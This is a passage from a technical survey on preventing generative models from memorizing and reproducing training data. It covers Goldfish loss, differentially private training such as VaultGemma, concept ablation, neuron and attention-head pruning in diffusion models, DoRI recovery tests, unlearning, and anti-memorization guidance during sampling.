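The choice of which tokens to drop from the loss matters because popular passages appear in many places. Suppose two websites publish the sentence "the ferry left the old harbour at dawn", and the second puts the heading "Travel" in front of it. A mask that drops every fourth word drops "the" and "dawn" on the first site. On the second, the heading shifts every word by one place, so the mask drops "left" and "at". Between the two copies, the model is still trained on every word, and the same can happen with a random mask because it drops different words in each copy.

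Hans and colleagues therefore let the preceding tokens decide. A hash function turns them into a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the loss ignores the next token if the number is below $1/k$. Here is how that could look with $k=4$ and a context of two words, with invented hash values:

| Preceding words | Hash value | Next word | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | 0.62 | left | yes |
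| ferry left | 0.48 | the | yes |
| left the | 0.91 | old | yes |
| the old | 0.35 | harbour | yes |
| old harbour | 0.11 | at | no |
| harbour at | 0.77 | dawn | yes |

The loss excludes "at" on both sites, because "old harbour" comes before it on both. But with such a short context, the model would never learn to write "at" after "old harbour" in any text. Even a seven-token context can be too short, and the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Hans and colleagues use 13 tokens, because sequences that long rarely recur unless someone has copied them.

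Dropping tokens from the training loss protects long passages much more than short ones. In an example from Hans and colleagues, every third token is dropped, and the model has a 99.9% chance of writing each trained token correctly and a 95% chance of guessing each dropped one. It then reproduces a 256-token passage about 1% of the time, compared with 77% under the ordinary loss. For a 16-token passage, the figures are 75% and 98%.

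Hans and colleagues tested the Goldfish loss under extreme conditions by training Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times over. With the ordinary loss, the model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim. With the Goldfish loss and $k=4$, it memorized none, though it still reproduced more of their wording, in scattered pieces, than a model not trained on them. In a more realistic run, they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With $k=3$ or $k=4$, its recall of those passages looked much like that of a model trained without them.

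The Goldfish loss barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. Its main drawback is extra training, since with $k=4$ a model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to compute the loss on 20 billion. It also does little to hide which documents the model trained on. One membership inference test still identified more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Unlike differential privacy, the Goldfish loss provides no formal privacy guarantee.

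Three tests from 2025 suggest that the method works in larger models:

- *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared the two losses in models with up to 8 billion parameters. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8B model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, with scores above 0.95 on Rouge-L, a measure of how much of the wording appears in the same order. The Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.
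- The Swiss developers of Apertus used the loss for a full training run of 15 trillion tokens. They planted book passages between one and 128 times in the data. According to *Apertus* (2025), which covers models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, recall of these passages stayed at the baseline level.
- *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the loss while training existing models further on Wikipedia. Exact copying fell to about the level of control text for both a 70B and a 405B model. It rose slightly as the 405B model trained, probably because that model had already memorized some of the dropped tokens in its original training.

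The first two used a much lighter mask than Hans and colleagues, dropping only about 2% of tokens. At that rate, about 36% of 50-token passages contain no dropped token ($0.98^{50}\approx0.36$). The comparison in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* had models generate 500 tokens, and almost every passage of that length contains a dropped token. So there is good evidence at scale that masking reduces long copies, but a light mask may be much less effective against the 50-token copies that the standard extraction test counts.

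### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

A developer who knew in advance which passages a model would memorize could remove only those passages, or stop the training run before it became expensive. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* tests two low-compute ways to predict what Pythia 12B will memorize: smaller models trained on the same data, and checkpoints from early in its own training.

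Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized passages that the finished 12B model also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized passages that the predictor had also memorized. Recall matters more for safety, because a false alarm wastes some effort, while a missed passage ends up memorized by the finished model. The compute shares below assume that training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data.

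| Predictor | Share of the full training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia 12B, 16% trained | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia 12B, 86% trained | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If the finished model memorizes 1,000 sensitive passages, checking the 70M model would identify 197 of them in advance. If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but a small model's failure to memorize it is weak evidence that the large one won't. Recall, the share of memorized passages identified in advance, exceeds 90% only after most of the training budget is spent. An earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for the partly trained models, which the researchers traced to an error in their code.

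The study advises developers who want to check whether a model memorizes particular passages to put them early in the training data, so that a partial run includes them. Placing passages early did not change whether Pythia memorized them.

### Training on noised images

Diffusion models offer another option because they learn each noise level separately. High noise levels determine an image's layout, and low ones determine its details. Shah and colleagues reasoned that a model could learn fine detail from the clean training images without copying them if it did not memorize at high noise.

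The method chooses a noise level $s$ and makes one noisy copy $y=x+s\eta$ of each training image $x$, where $\eta$ is random noise. The copy stays fixed throughout training. At noise levels below $s$, the network trains on the clean images as usual. At higher levels, it trains only on the noisy copies, with more noise added.

The network still has to estimate a clean image, although at these levels it never sees one. The fix is to work out what a clean estimate implies about the noisy copy. If the input $z$ has total noise level $\sigma$, a fraction $s^2/\sigma^2$ of the noise variance was already in $y$. The best estimate of $y$ therefore lies that fraction of the way from the clean estimate $D(z)$ to $z$. In the notation used for the optimal denoiser, the loss becomes

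$$\left\lVert\left(1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)D(z)+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,z-y\right\rVert^2.$$

Training on noisy copies of the images teaches the network the same function as ordinary training if data is unlimited. When there are few images, the network can at worst memorize those noisy copies at high noise levels.

A model reveals much less about an image if it memorizes only a noisy copy. Suppose an ordinary model has memorized a photograph, and someone takes 100 half-finished outputs from it at noise level $s$. Each contains the photograph under different noise, so averaging them nearly recovers it. A model trained by the new method would produce the same noisy copy 100 times, so averaging would not remove the noise. Shah and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with one training image, that $m$ such outputs from the ordinary model carry $m$ times as much information about the image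 as $m$ outputs from the new one.

The experiments used 300 photographs of faces, few enough that ordinary training leads to a lot of copying. With a well-chosen noise level $s$, the models copied less and also produced better images than ordinary training did. If $s$ was too low, the noisy copies were almost clean, and if it was too high, nearly all training used the clean images. In both cases, the results returned to those of ordinary training.

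This is the best evidence that a model can produce high-quality images without copying its training data, but it has gaps. The proof covers only the high-noise stage, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that a model which memorizes just at low noise will not produce copies. Their theory also suggests that good quality may require some memorization at low noise, for the same reason that Feldman gave for classifiers. The 300 photographs are also far fewer than the billions of captioned images used to train a commercial model.

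### Differentially private training

None of the methods so far can rule out that a model has memorized a particular example. Differentially private training limits this by design. The usual procedure, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training step in two ways. Normally, the program computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the change to the parameters that would best reduce the loss on that example, and then averages the gradients. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise in proportion to $C$:

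$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,m^2C^2I)\right).$$

Here $B$ is the batch size and $m$ is the noise multiplier. Clipping prevents any one example from changing the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. The final $\varepsilon$ depends on $m$, the number of steps and how often each example is used.

The largest test so far is VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$, with $m\approx0.61$ and batches of about 518,000 sequences. The batches have to be this large because noise is added to all billion parameters. The length of the noise vector is about $0.61\,C\sqrt{10^9}$, or roughly 19,000 times $C$, whereas a batch of 1,000 examples could contribute at most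 1,000 times $C$.

Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no copies, even when they allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. That allowance makes the result much more convincing, because approximate copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones in the ordinary Gemma 3 models, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

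Training with privacy noise greatly reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3. Sinha and colleagues judged its overall performance close to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

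Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma also makes more false statements. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 XL scored 39.1%, although its training data predate the articles. The noise seems to spread the model's probability over more possible next words, so when the model has failed to learn a fact, it often writes a wrong one instead of leaving it out.

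A small experiment tested how often a model trained with privacy noise has to see a fact to learn it. The experiment trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without privacy noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon=30$, which is already a weak guarantee, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, it learned none, even with 60. These thresholds will differ in other settings. For example, VaultGemma learned some facts at $\varepsilon=2$ because it was trained on far more data with much larger batches.

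VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, while a long document may fill many sequences, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training data. With $\varepsilon=2$, training on one sequence can make an output at most about 7 times as likely. Each repetition raises this limit, and for seven copies it is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million times. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers still need to remove duplicates when they train with differential privacy.

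Adding the noise only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but it protects only the fine-tuning data, and whatever the model memorized earlier remains. The noise also impairs learning here. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on new articles about AI. Without noise, the share of correct claims on those topics rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With noise at $\varepsilon=8$, it was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable about them.

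There is less evidence for image models. In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their CIFAR-10 diffusion models, but training failed even with a very weak privacy guarantee. In 2025, Wei and colleagues still described balancing efficiency and performance as the main challenge for such methods.

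## Editing a trained model: concept ablation and the removal of memorizing weights

Developers sometimes learn only after training a model that it reproduces a particular training image. Retraining without that image would take about as much compute as the original training, so they may prefer to edit the existing weights. They can fine-tune the model so that the image's caption produces a different image, or find the few units that trigger the copying and switch them off. Both approaches stop most copying from the original caption, but the image can often still be recovered from the edited model.

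### Concept ablation

Concept ablation fine-tunes an image model so that a target prompt, such as "a cute little Grumpy Cat", produces the kind of image that the model would generate for a broader anchor prompt, such as "a cute little cat". Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues proposed it in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) as a way for creators to opt out of a model that has already been trained.

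They first tried raising the model's loss on the target. With longer training, the images turned into noise, and pictures of related subjects got worse. An anchor avoids this by giving the model something specific to produce instead.

The training data come from the model itself. For Grumpy Cat, ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts containing the word "cat", and the original model generated 1,000 images from them. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" turned each anchor prompt $c$ into a target prompt $c^*$. The *model-based* version of the method then adds noise to a generated image and trains the network to make the same prediction for both prompts:

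$$L_{\text{model}}=\mathbb E\left[w_t\left\lVert \text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^*)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts in the loss, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed. Without the stop-gradient, the network could also lower the loss by making ordinary cats look more like Grumpy Cat.

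The loss is designed to make the distribution of images the model generates for the target match the distribution it generates for the anchor. Kumari and colleagues measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two means, which reduces to the difference between the two noise predictions. The anchor's prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model, but to save memory they use the network they are training and assume that its response to the anchor barely changes.

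The *noise-based* version pairs the image of an ordinary cat with the Grumpy Cat prompt and applies the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb E\left[w_t\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c^*)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The two versions should produce nearly the same result, because the network's prediction for the anchor is its estimate of the average noise. The actual noise varies around that average, which may be why the noise-based version learned more slowly. It also did worse at removing some characters, such as the fish Nemo. Both versions can include ordinary training on the anchor images, so that the model can still generate other cats after Grumpy Cat is removed.

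Kumari and colleagues compared three choices of weights to update:

- **The text embedding**, which represents the words of the prompt. This removed the exact name, but a small spelling mistake brought the character back.
- **The key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers**, through which the prompt enters the denoising network. This also worked for misspelled names.
- **The whole denoising network**, which gave the best results for memorized images.

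### Results for objects and styles

The tests covered four characters (Grumpy Cat, Snoopy, Nemo and R2D2) and four painters (Van Gogh, Dalí, Monet and Greg Rutkowski). Removing each one took about five minutes. After Grumpy Cat was removed, images made from Grumpy Cat prompts had a CLIP similarity of about 0.65 to that name, while images of related subjects had a similarity of about 0.80 to their own names. General image quality hardly changed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better models, averaged 16.99 for the edited models and was 16.35 for the original.

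Ablation did not always block indirect prompts. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from a model, it still generated *The Starry Night* when prompted with the title, until they ablated the title as well. Removing Van Gogh's style also slightly degraded images in the style of Monet.

Garg and Tiwari (2024), in *Unmasking the Veil*, repeated the experiments and had less trouble with indirect prompts. Their edited model did not draw R2D2 from a description of a white and blue droid, or use Van Gogh's style for "Vase with 15 sunflowers". Brand logos were harder to remove. The Starbucks logo remained after ordinary object ablation and disappeared only when they updated the whole network, and that update seems to have made the model worse at logos in general. They give only a few examples of each kind.

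### Results for memorized images

A memorized photograph has no natural anchor. The caption of the copied portrait is "Ann Graham Lotz", and a broader prompt might still produce the same image. Kumari and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT for other descriptions of each image's content, many of which also produced the copy. They used ten descriptions that rarely produced it as anchors, and three that often did as targets, along with the original caption. They also filtered copies out of the generated training images.

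They tested eight images and counted an output as a copy if its SSCD similarity to the memorized image was at least 0.5. Ablation reduced the average share of copies from 60.1% to 0.3%. The share fell from 26.5% to zero for the Lotz portrait and from 100% to zero for an image linked to the video game *The Long Dark*. The highest share for any image after ablation was 1.5%. But these percentages come from the same captions that the fine-tuning targeted, so they are weak evidence of how often other prompts produce copies.

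After using this version of the method to remove "bitcoin", Garg and Tiwari tried another prompt, a sentence about the volatile prices of cryptocurrencies, and the model drew bitcoins again. That is weak evidence of copying, since a new picture of a bitcoin is not a copy of a training image.

Removing a concept is a different task from removing one memorized image. If a model has forgotten cars, no prompt should produce one, but removing a single photograph of a car should leave every other car alone, as Kowalczuk and colleagues point out. Concept ablation redirects a set of prompts, so it suits a character whom people ask for by name, but not necessarily a photograph that many unrelated inputs may produce.

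Kowalczuk and colleagues ran a larger test on 112 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies verbatim. They fine-tuned for 15 times as long as Kumari and colleagues had, and the original captions still produced copies of 29% of the images. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 0.3%, because it counts an image as copied if at least one of ten outputs has a similarity above 0.7. Part of the failure came from the anchors. For seven images, ChatGPT could not write a usable description that avoided the copy, so those images stayed in the model.

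### Finding the neurons, weights and heads involved

If only a few neurons take part in copying a training image, a developer could switch them off without fine-tuning. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in the value layers of cross-attention, which carry the content of the prompt into the image. Each neuron is one output of a value layer.

Their method, NeMo, needs a quick test of whether switching off a neuron has worked. With most prompts, the first denoising step depends heavily on the starting noise, but with a memorized caption it heads towards the same image every time. NeMo runs this one step from several different noises and measures how similar the predicted changes are. It treats the caption as memorized if the highest similarity exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions. The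 search has two stages:

1. **Selecting candidates.** NeMo compares each neuron's activation for the memorized caption with its usual range, and switches off those more than five standard deviations from their average. If the similarity is still too high, it lowers the limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.
2. **Refining the set.** It switches the candidates back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time. Only those whose return brings the copying back stay off.

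The median number of neurons was 4 for a verbatim copy and 21 for a template copy. Without the second stage, the medians would have been 26.5 and 674.5. For 28 captions, a single neuron was enough. Some neurons were involved in many captions. Two of them, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the verbatim cases.

For verbatim copies, switching off the selected neurons lowered the median SSCD similarity to the original image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. The outputs matched their prompts about as well as before, and image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 neurons switched off.

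Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, removed individual weights from a different part of the network, the feed-forward layers. They adapted Wanda, a method for shrinking language models, which scores the weight $W_{ij}$ by

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert H_j\rVert_2,$$

where $H_j$ contains the activations of input $j$ for a set of memorized captions. A large weight scores low if its input is nearly always close to zero. The method sets a weight to zero if its score is in the top 1% of its row and is higher than the same weight's score for an empty prompt.

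The selection rule picked largely the same weights for different groups of memorized captions. Chavhan and colleagues concluded that memorized images share a small region of the network and that a single edit could therefore deal with all of them. However, the rule compares memorized captions with an empty prompt rather than with ordinary captions, so some of the shared weights may respond to any text.

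Di and colleagues measured image quality on the memorized captions themselves and found a clearer loss from these edits. An automatic rating fell from 4.02 to 3.63 with NeMo and to 3.55 with Wanda. They also extended NeMo to handle captions that each lead to copies of several training images. Their version sorts the 500 known captions into 12 groups and, for each group, switches off every neuron that NeMo finds for any caption in it. This removed somewhat more copying and lowered the rating to 3.52, but many captions still led to copies of more than one image.

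The most recent method works on attention heads, the parallel units within a cross-attention layer. Each head computes a map of how strongly every part of the image draws on every word of the prompt. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compare a head's map with the prompt, $A^c$, and its map without the prompt, $A^u$:

$$S=1-\cos(A^c,A^u).$$

The heads in a layer have similar scores for ordinary captions, but for memorized captions a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers score far above the rest. Suppressing the top three heads in each of these layers greatly reduced copying. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, and suppressing the bottom three had almost none.

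Switching a head off entirely also removes useful information about the prompt. Lian and colleagues instead remove only the part of its output that lies along the difference the prompt makes. If $h^c$ and $h^u$ are the head's outputs with and without the prompt, and $r=h^c-h^u$, the new output is

$$\tilde h=h^c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle h^c,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The correction happens during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

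On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 memorized captions, applying the correction in four layers reduced the average SSCD similarity from 0.51 to 0.16. It also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, from 0.301 to 0.259. Zeroing the same heads reduced copying equally but lowered the CLIP score to 0.248. Applying the correction in all 16 layers cut the similarity to 0.07, but the CLIP score dropped to 0.174, so the images matched their captions much less closely. On ordinary captions, the four-layer version made almost no difference.

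The selected heads contained 61.4% of the neurons that NeMo had found, and 77.1% of those in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three heads picked at random from each layer would contain about 37.5% of the neurons. The two methods therefore agree well above chance on where a memorized caption takes effect.

### Whether the image is gone

All these tests enter a caption and check whether the model produces a copy. An edited model could pass because the caption no longer triggers the image, even if the image is still stored in the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues built DoRI to distinguish this case from actual removal. It searches for another input that produces the image, without changing the edited model.

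The search starts from the caption's embedding, the list of numbers that the denoising network receives in place of the words. DoRI adds random noise to the memorized image, has the network predict that noise, and adjusts the embedding to reduce the error. After 50 such steps, it generates ten images from the new embedding. The table gives the share of verbatim memorized images that at least one of the ten outputs copied.

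| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Original caption | Embedding found by DoRI |
|---|---|---|
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| After concept ablation | 29% | 97% |
| After fine-tuning against DoRI | 0% | 2% |

One objection is that the search itself could be putting the image into the embedding. An embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than enough to hold the 16,384 in the compressed image. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. With 1,000 steps, they made the model reproduce all of 100 ordinary photographs that it had not memorized.

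The evidence therefore rests on how quickly DoRI recovers images. It needed about 500 steps to recover unmemorized images, and recovered at most 2% of them when limited to 50. After NeMo, it recovered 73% of the memorized images in a single step. That gap is hard to explain unless the edited model still contains much information about the memorized images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization is not local at all. They give three reasons:

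- **Many inputs lead to the same image.** For one memorized image, they started the search from 100 random points. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were even further apart than the starting points.
- **These inputs activate the network differently.** In the layers that NeMo edits, the activations differed about as much as they do between captions of different memorized images. The results were similar in the rest of the denoising network.
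- **The methods select different weights for different inputs.** For two embeddings that produce the same image, the sets of weights that Wanda selected overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's sets overlapped by about 60% in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons.

Stronger pruning did not solve the problem. NeMo selected new neurons when run again on the embeddings that DoRI had found, but DoRI then found new embeddings. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% removed the images but badly damaged the model.

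The first reason is strong evidence that no single input triggers a memorized image, though it comes from one image. The other two are weaker evidence about where the model stores the image. Two inputs can activate the network differently and still draw on the same weights, and the comparison of selected weights covers only the layers that the pruning methods edit. The image could be concentrated in weights outside those layers, such as the self-attention weights. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, when they wrote that the neurons they identified trigger copying that other parts of the network carry out.

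The attention-head result fits this account, despite the paper's title. Lian and colleagues show that a few heads carry the influence of a memorized caption, but not that those heads store the image itself. They did not test inputs like DoRI's. Their method might resist some of these inputs because it selects heads separately for each prompt, but anyone with the weights could turn it off.

DoRI needs full access to the weights, and Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for ordinary text prompts that would bring the images back after pruning but found none. Pruning may therefore be enough for a service that accepts only text, but it isn't enough for a model that anyone can download, or when the law requires the data to be deleted.

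Their own remedy updates the whole denoising network. It repeatedly runs DoRI to find embeddings that produce a memorized image, then trains the network to respond to them with similar but different pictures made with a pruned model. Ordinary training on other captioned images preserves the model's general ability. After five passes, DoRI could recover only 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices and takes less compute, did not work. Like the pruning methods, this one needs a list of the memorized images, so it can't remove copies that nobody has discovered.

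### Unlearning memorized text

The simplest way to remove a passage from a language model is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the passage less probable. Too much of it worsens the other text the model generates, much as raising the loss on Grumpy Cat damaged other images. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on text the model should keep.

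A model can pass the standard extraction test after very little unlearning, because the test finds no copy if one word of the suffix differs from the original. Measuring the passage's probability, or prompting the model from several points within the passage, would be a stricter check.

Further training can also undo the removal. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning an unlearned language model on a small amount of loosely related text can bring back what it had supposedly forgotten. In one case, a model fine-tuned on general encyclopedia-style information about the Harry Potter series produced memorized text from the books verbatim. Such information contains little of the novels' wording, so the model had probably kept the text through the unlearning.

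The image model that Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned against DoRI held up better under further training, after which 3% of the memorized images were recoverable. But they trained it further on ordinary images, which is a milder test than training on material related to what the model was supposed to forget.

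## Steering generation away from copies

Most ways of editing a trained image model need a list of the images it has memorized. Checks made during generation can often do without one, because signs of copying usually appear in the first few denoising steps. The sampler can then steer the image away from the copy before it is finished. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded the model can switch the check off. The method is therefore better suited to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

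### The noise-prediction gap

Because a memorized prompt leads to much the same picture whatever the starting noise, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that such a prompt must pull unusually hard. Classifier-free guidance already computes that pull, since it predicts the noise both with and without the prompt. Their detection score is the average size of the difference over $T$ steps:

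$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right\rVert_2.$$

A prompt counts as memorized if $d$ exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets by measuring $d$ on ordinary prompts. The test needs no training images and almost no extra computation.

Wen and colleagues tried the test on Stable Diffusion 1 with 500 prompts from Webster's list and 2,000 others that they assumed the model had not memorized. The table gives the share of memorized prompts the test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

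| Images per prompt | Steps measured | Memorized prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First only | 76.0% |
| 1 | First 10 | 94.4% |
| 4 | First 10 | 98.2% |
| 32 | First 10 | 98.8% |

The older approach of generating many images and looking for near-identical ones caught only 53%, even with 32 finished images per prompt. Template copies had somewhat smaller gaps than verbatim ones, probably because the prompt fixes only part of the picture.

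A false-alarm rate of 1% is still high if copying is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is memorized, then out of a million prompts, the ten-step test on a single image would catch 944 of the 1,000 memorized ones and also flag about 9,990 harmless ones. Most of the prompts refused by a service that rejected every flagged prompt would be harmless, so a mild correction makes more sense than a refusal.

Kim and colleagues' account of copying explains why a large gap early in generation is a sign of a memorized prompt. The gap is the distance between the model's estimates of the finished image with and without the prompt, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise level. If the prompt is memorized, the two estimates are far apart early on. The gap closes once both reach the training image, so a small gap late in the process doesn't show that the picture is new.

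### Changing the prompt

The gap can also show which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues calculate how much it changes when each token's embedding is altered slightly. In their examples, replacing the two most influential tokens stopped the copying, while larger changes to other words, including removing an artist's name, did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or trivial words that people would be unlikely to suspect, so banning an obvious word may achieve little. The image service Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid reproducing a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but other prompts could still produce it.

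A program can make the change automatically. Before generation starts, it adjusts the prompt's embedding $e$ to reduce the gap at the first step,

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_T,T,e)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T,T,\varnothing)\right\rVert_2,$$

and stops when the gap reaches a target value, so that the embedding stays close to its original meaning. This took at most ten adjustments and six seconds. A lower target reduces copying further but makes the picture match the prompt less well.

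Wen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others. Adjusting the prompts gave a better balance between avoiding copies and following the prompt than inserting random words did. They also used the gap during training, skipping any example for which it was too large. This made fine-tuning about 10% slower.

### Anti-memorization guidance

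A large gap suggests that the model is copying something, but not what. Anti-memorization guidance compares the emerging picture with the training images themselves, and so can steer away from a particular one. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, introduced it. At each denoising step, the sampler does the following:

1. It estimates the final image from the current noisy one by removing all the predicted noise at once: $\hat x_0=(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. For Stable Diffusion, it then decodes this estimate into pixels.
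2. It finds the training image most similar to the estimate and records their similarity, $\sigma_t$. For Stable Diffusion, this is the SSCD similarity.
3. It compares $\sigma_t$ with a threshold $\lambda_t$.
4. If the similarity is above the threshold, it adds three corrections to the noise prediction. Otherwise it changes nothing.

The update rule is

$$\hat\epsilon\leftarrow\hat\epsilon+\mathbf 1[\sigma_t>\lambda_t]\,(G_{\text{spe}}+G_{\text{dup}}+G_{\text{sim}}),$$

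where the term $\mathbf 1[\sigma_t>\lambda_t]$ is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

The correction $G_{\text{spe}}$ deals with prompts so specific that they single out one training image. It undoes part of the classifier-free guidance:

$$G_{\text{spe}}=-s_1\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right],\qquad s_1=\max(\min(c_1\sigma_t,\,w-1),\,0).$$

Here $w$ is the guidance scale and $c_1$ a constant, so the correction grows with the similarity.

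$G_{\text{dup}}$ deals with captions that occur many times in the training set. It takes the caption $y_n$ of the nearest training image and steers away from it:

$$G_{\text{dup}}=-s_2\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y_n)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right],\qquad s_2=\max(\min(c_2\sigma_t,\,w-s_1-1),\,0).$$

With a guidance scale of 7.5 and $s_1=3$, the prompt's effective scale falls to 4.5, and $s_2$ can be at most 3.5. If the nearest image's caption is identical to the prompt, the two corrections add up and the scale can fall to 1. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction without amplification. The limits on $s_1$ and $s_2$ keep the scale from going lower, so that the picture still follows the prompt.

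But a model can copy without any amplification, so these two corrections can't be relied on alone. $G_{\text{sim}}$ pushes directly away from the nearest training image:

$$G_{\text{sim}}=c_3\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\sigma_t.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\sigma_t$ is the change to the noisy picture that would raise the similarity fastest. Adding this gradient to the predicted noise makes the sampler remove it from the picture.

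### Results, and why acting selectively matters

On the prompts that Chen and colleagues used, 44.85% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. With anti-memorization guidance, none did, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell only from 28.0 to 27.0. Randomly replacing words in the prompt instead left 15% of outputs above the threshold and cut the CLIP score to 22.6.

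Without the $G_{\text{sim}}$ correction, 31.6% of the outputs were still copies. With $G_{\text{sim}}$ and only one of the other two corrections, the copies disappeared but image quality was worse. FID, which is lower for better images, was about 120, compared with 99 for all three together. The two text-based corrections help reduce copying by blending predictions that the model would make anyway, so $G_{\text{sim}}$ does not have to distort the picture as much.

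The threshold matters even more for quality. In a test on a CIFAR-10 model that takes no prompts, 0.93% of outputs were copies and FID was 7.44 without correction. Applying the correction only when the picture's resemblance to a training image passed the threshold removed the copies and left FID at 7.25. Applying it at every step also removed them, but FID rose to 257, which means the images were ruined.

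If the sampler detects a likely copy while the image's layout is still forming, it can steer towards a different layout. It stops correcting once the similarity has dropped, because correcting through the final steps would also damage the details.

The first estimates during generation are blurry and resemble no training image closely, so the threshold has to start lower to detect copies early. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured similarity as the negative of the relative distance score from Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, and counted anything above −1.4 as a copy. They raised the threshold for correction from about −1.95 in the noisiest steps to −1.5 at the end. With a constant threshold, the sampler detected some copies too late to change the layout. It then lowered the similarity by adding noise to the background, and 0.04% of the outputs remained copies.

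The method guarantees only a low score on the chosen measure, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a guarantee against memorization. Their main tests used the same measure to steer generation and to evaluate the images, so an image that still looked copied to a person could have passed. Di and colleagues found that SSCD with a threshold of 0.5 is poor at detecting template copies.

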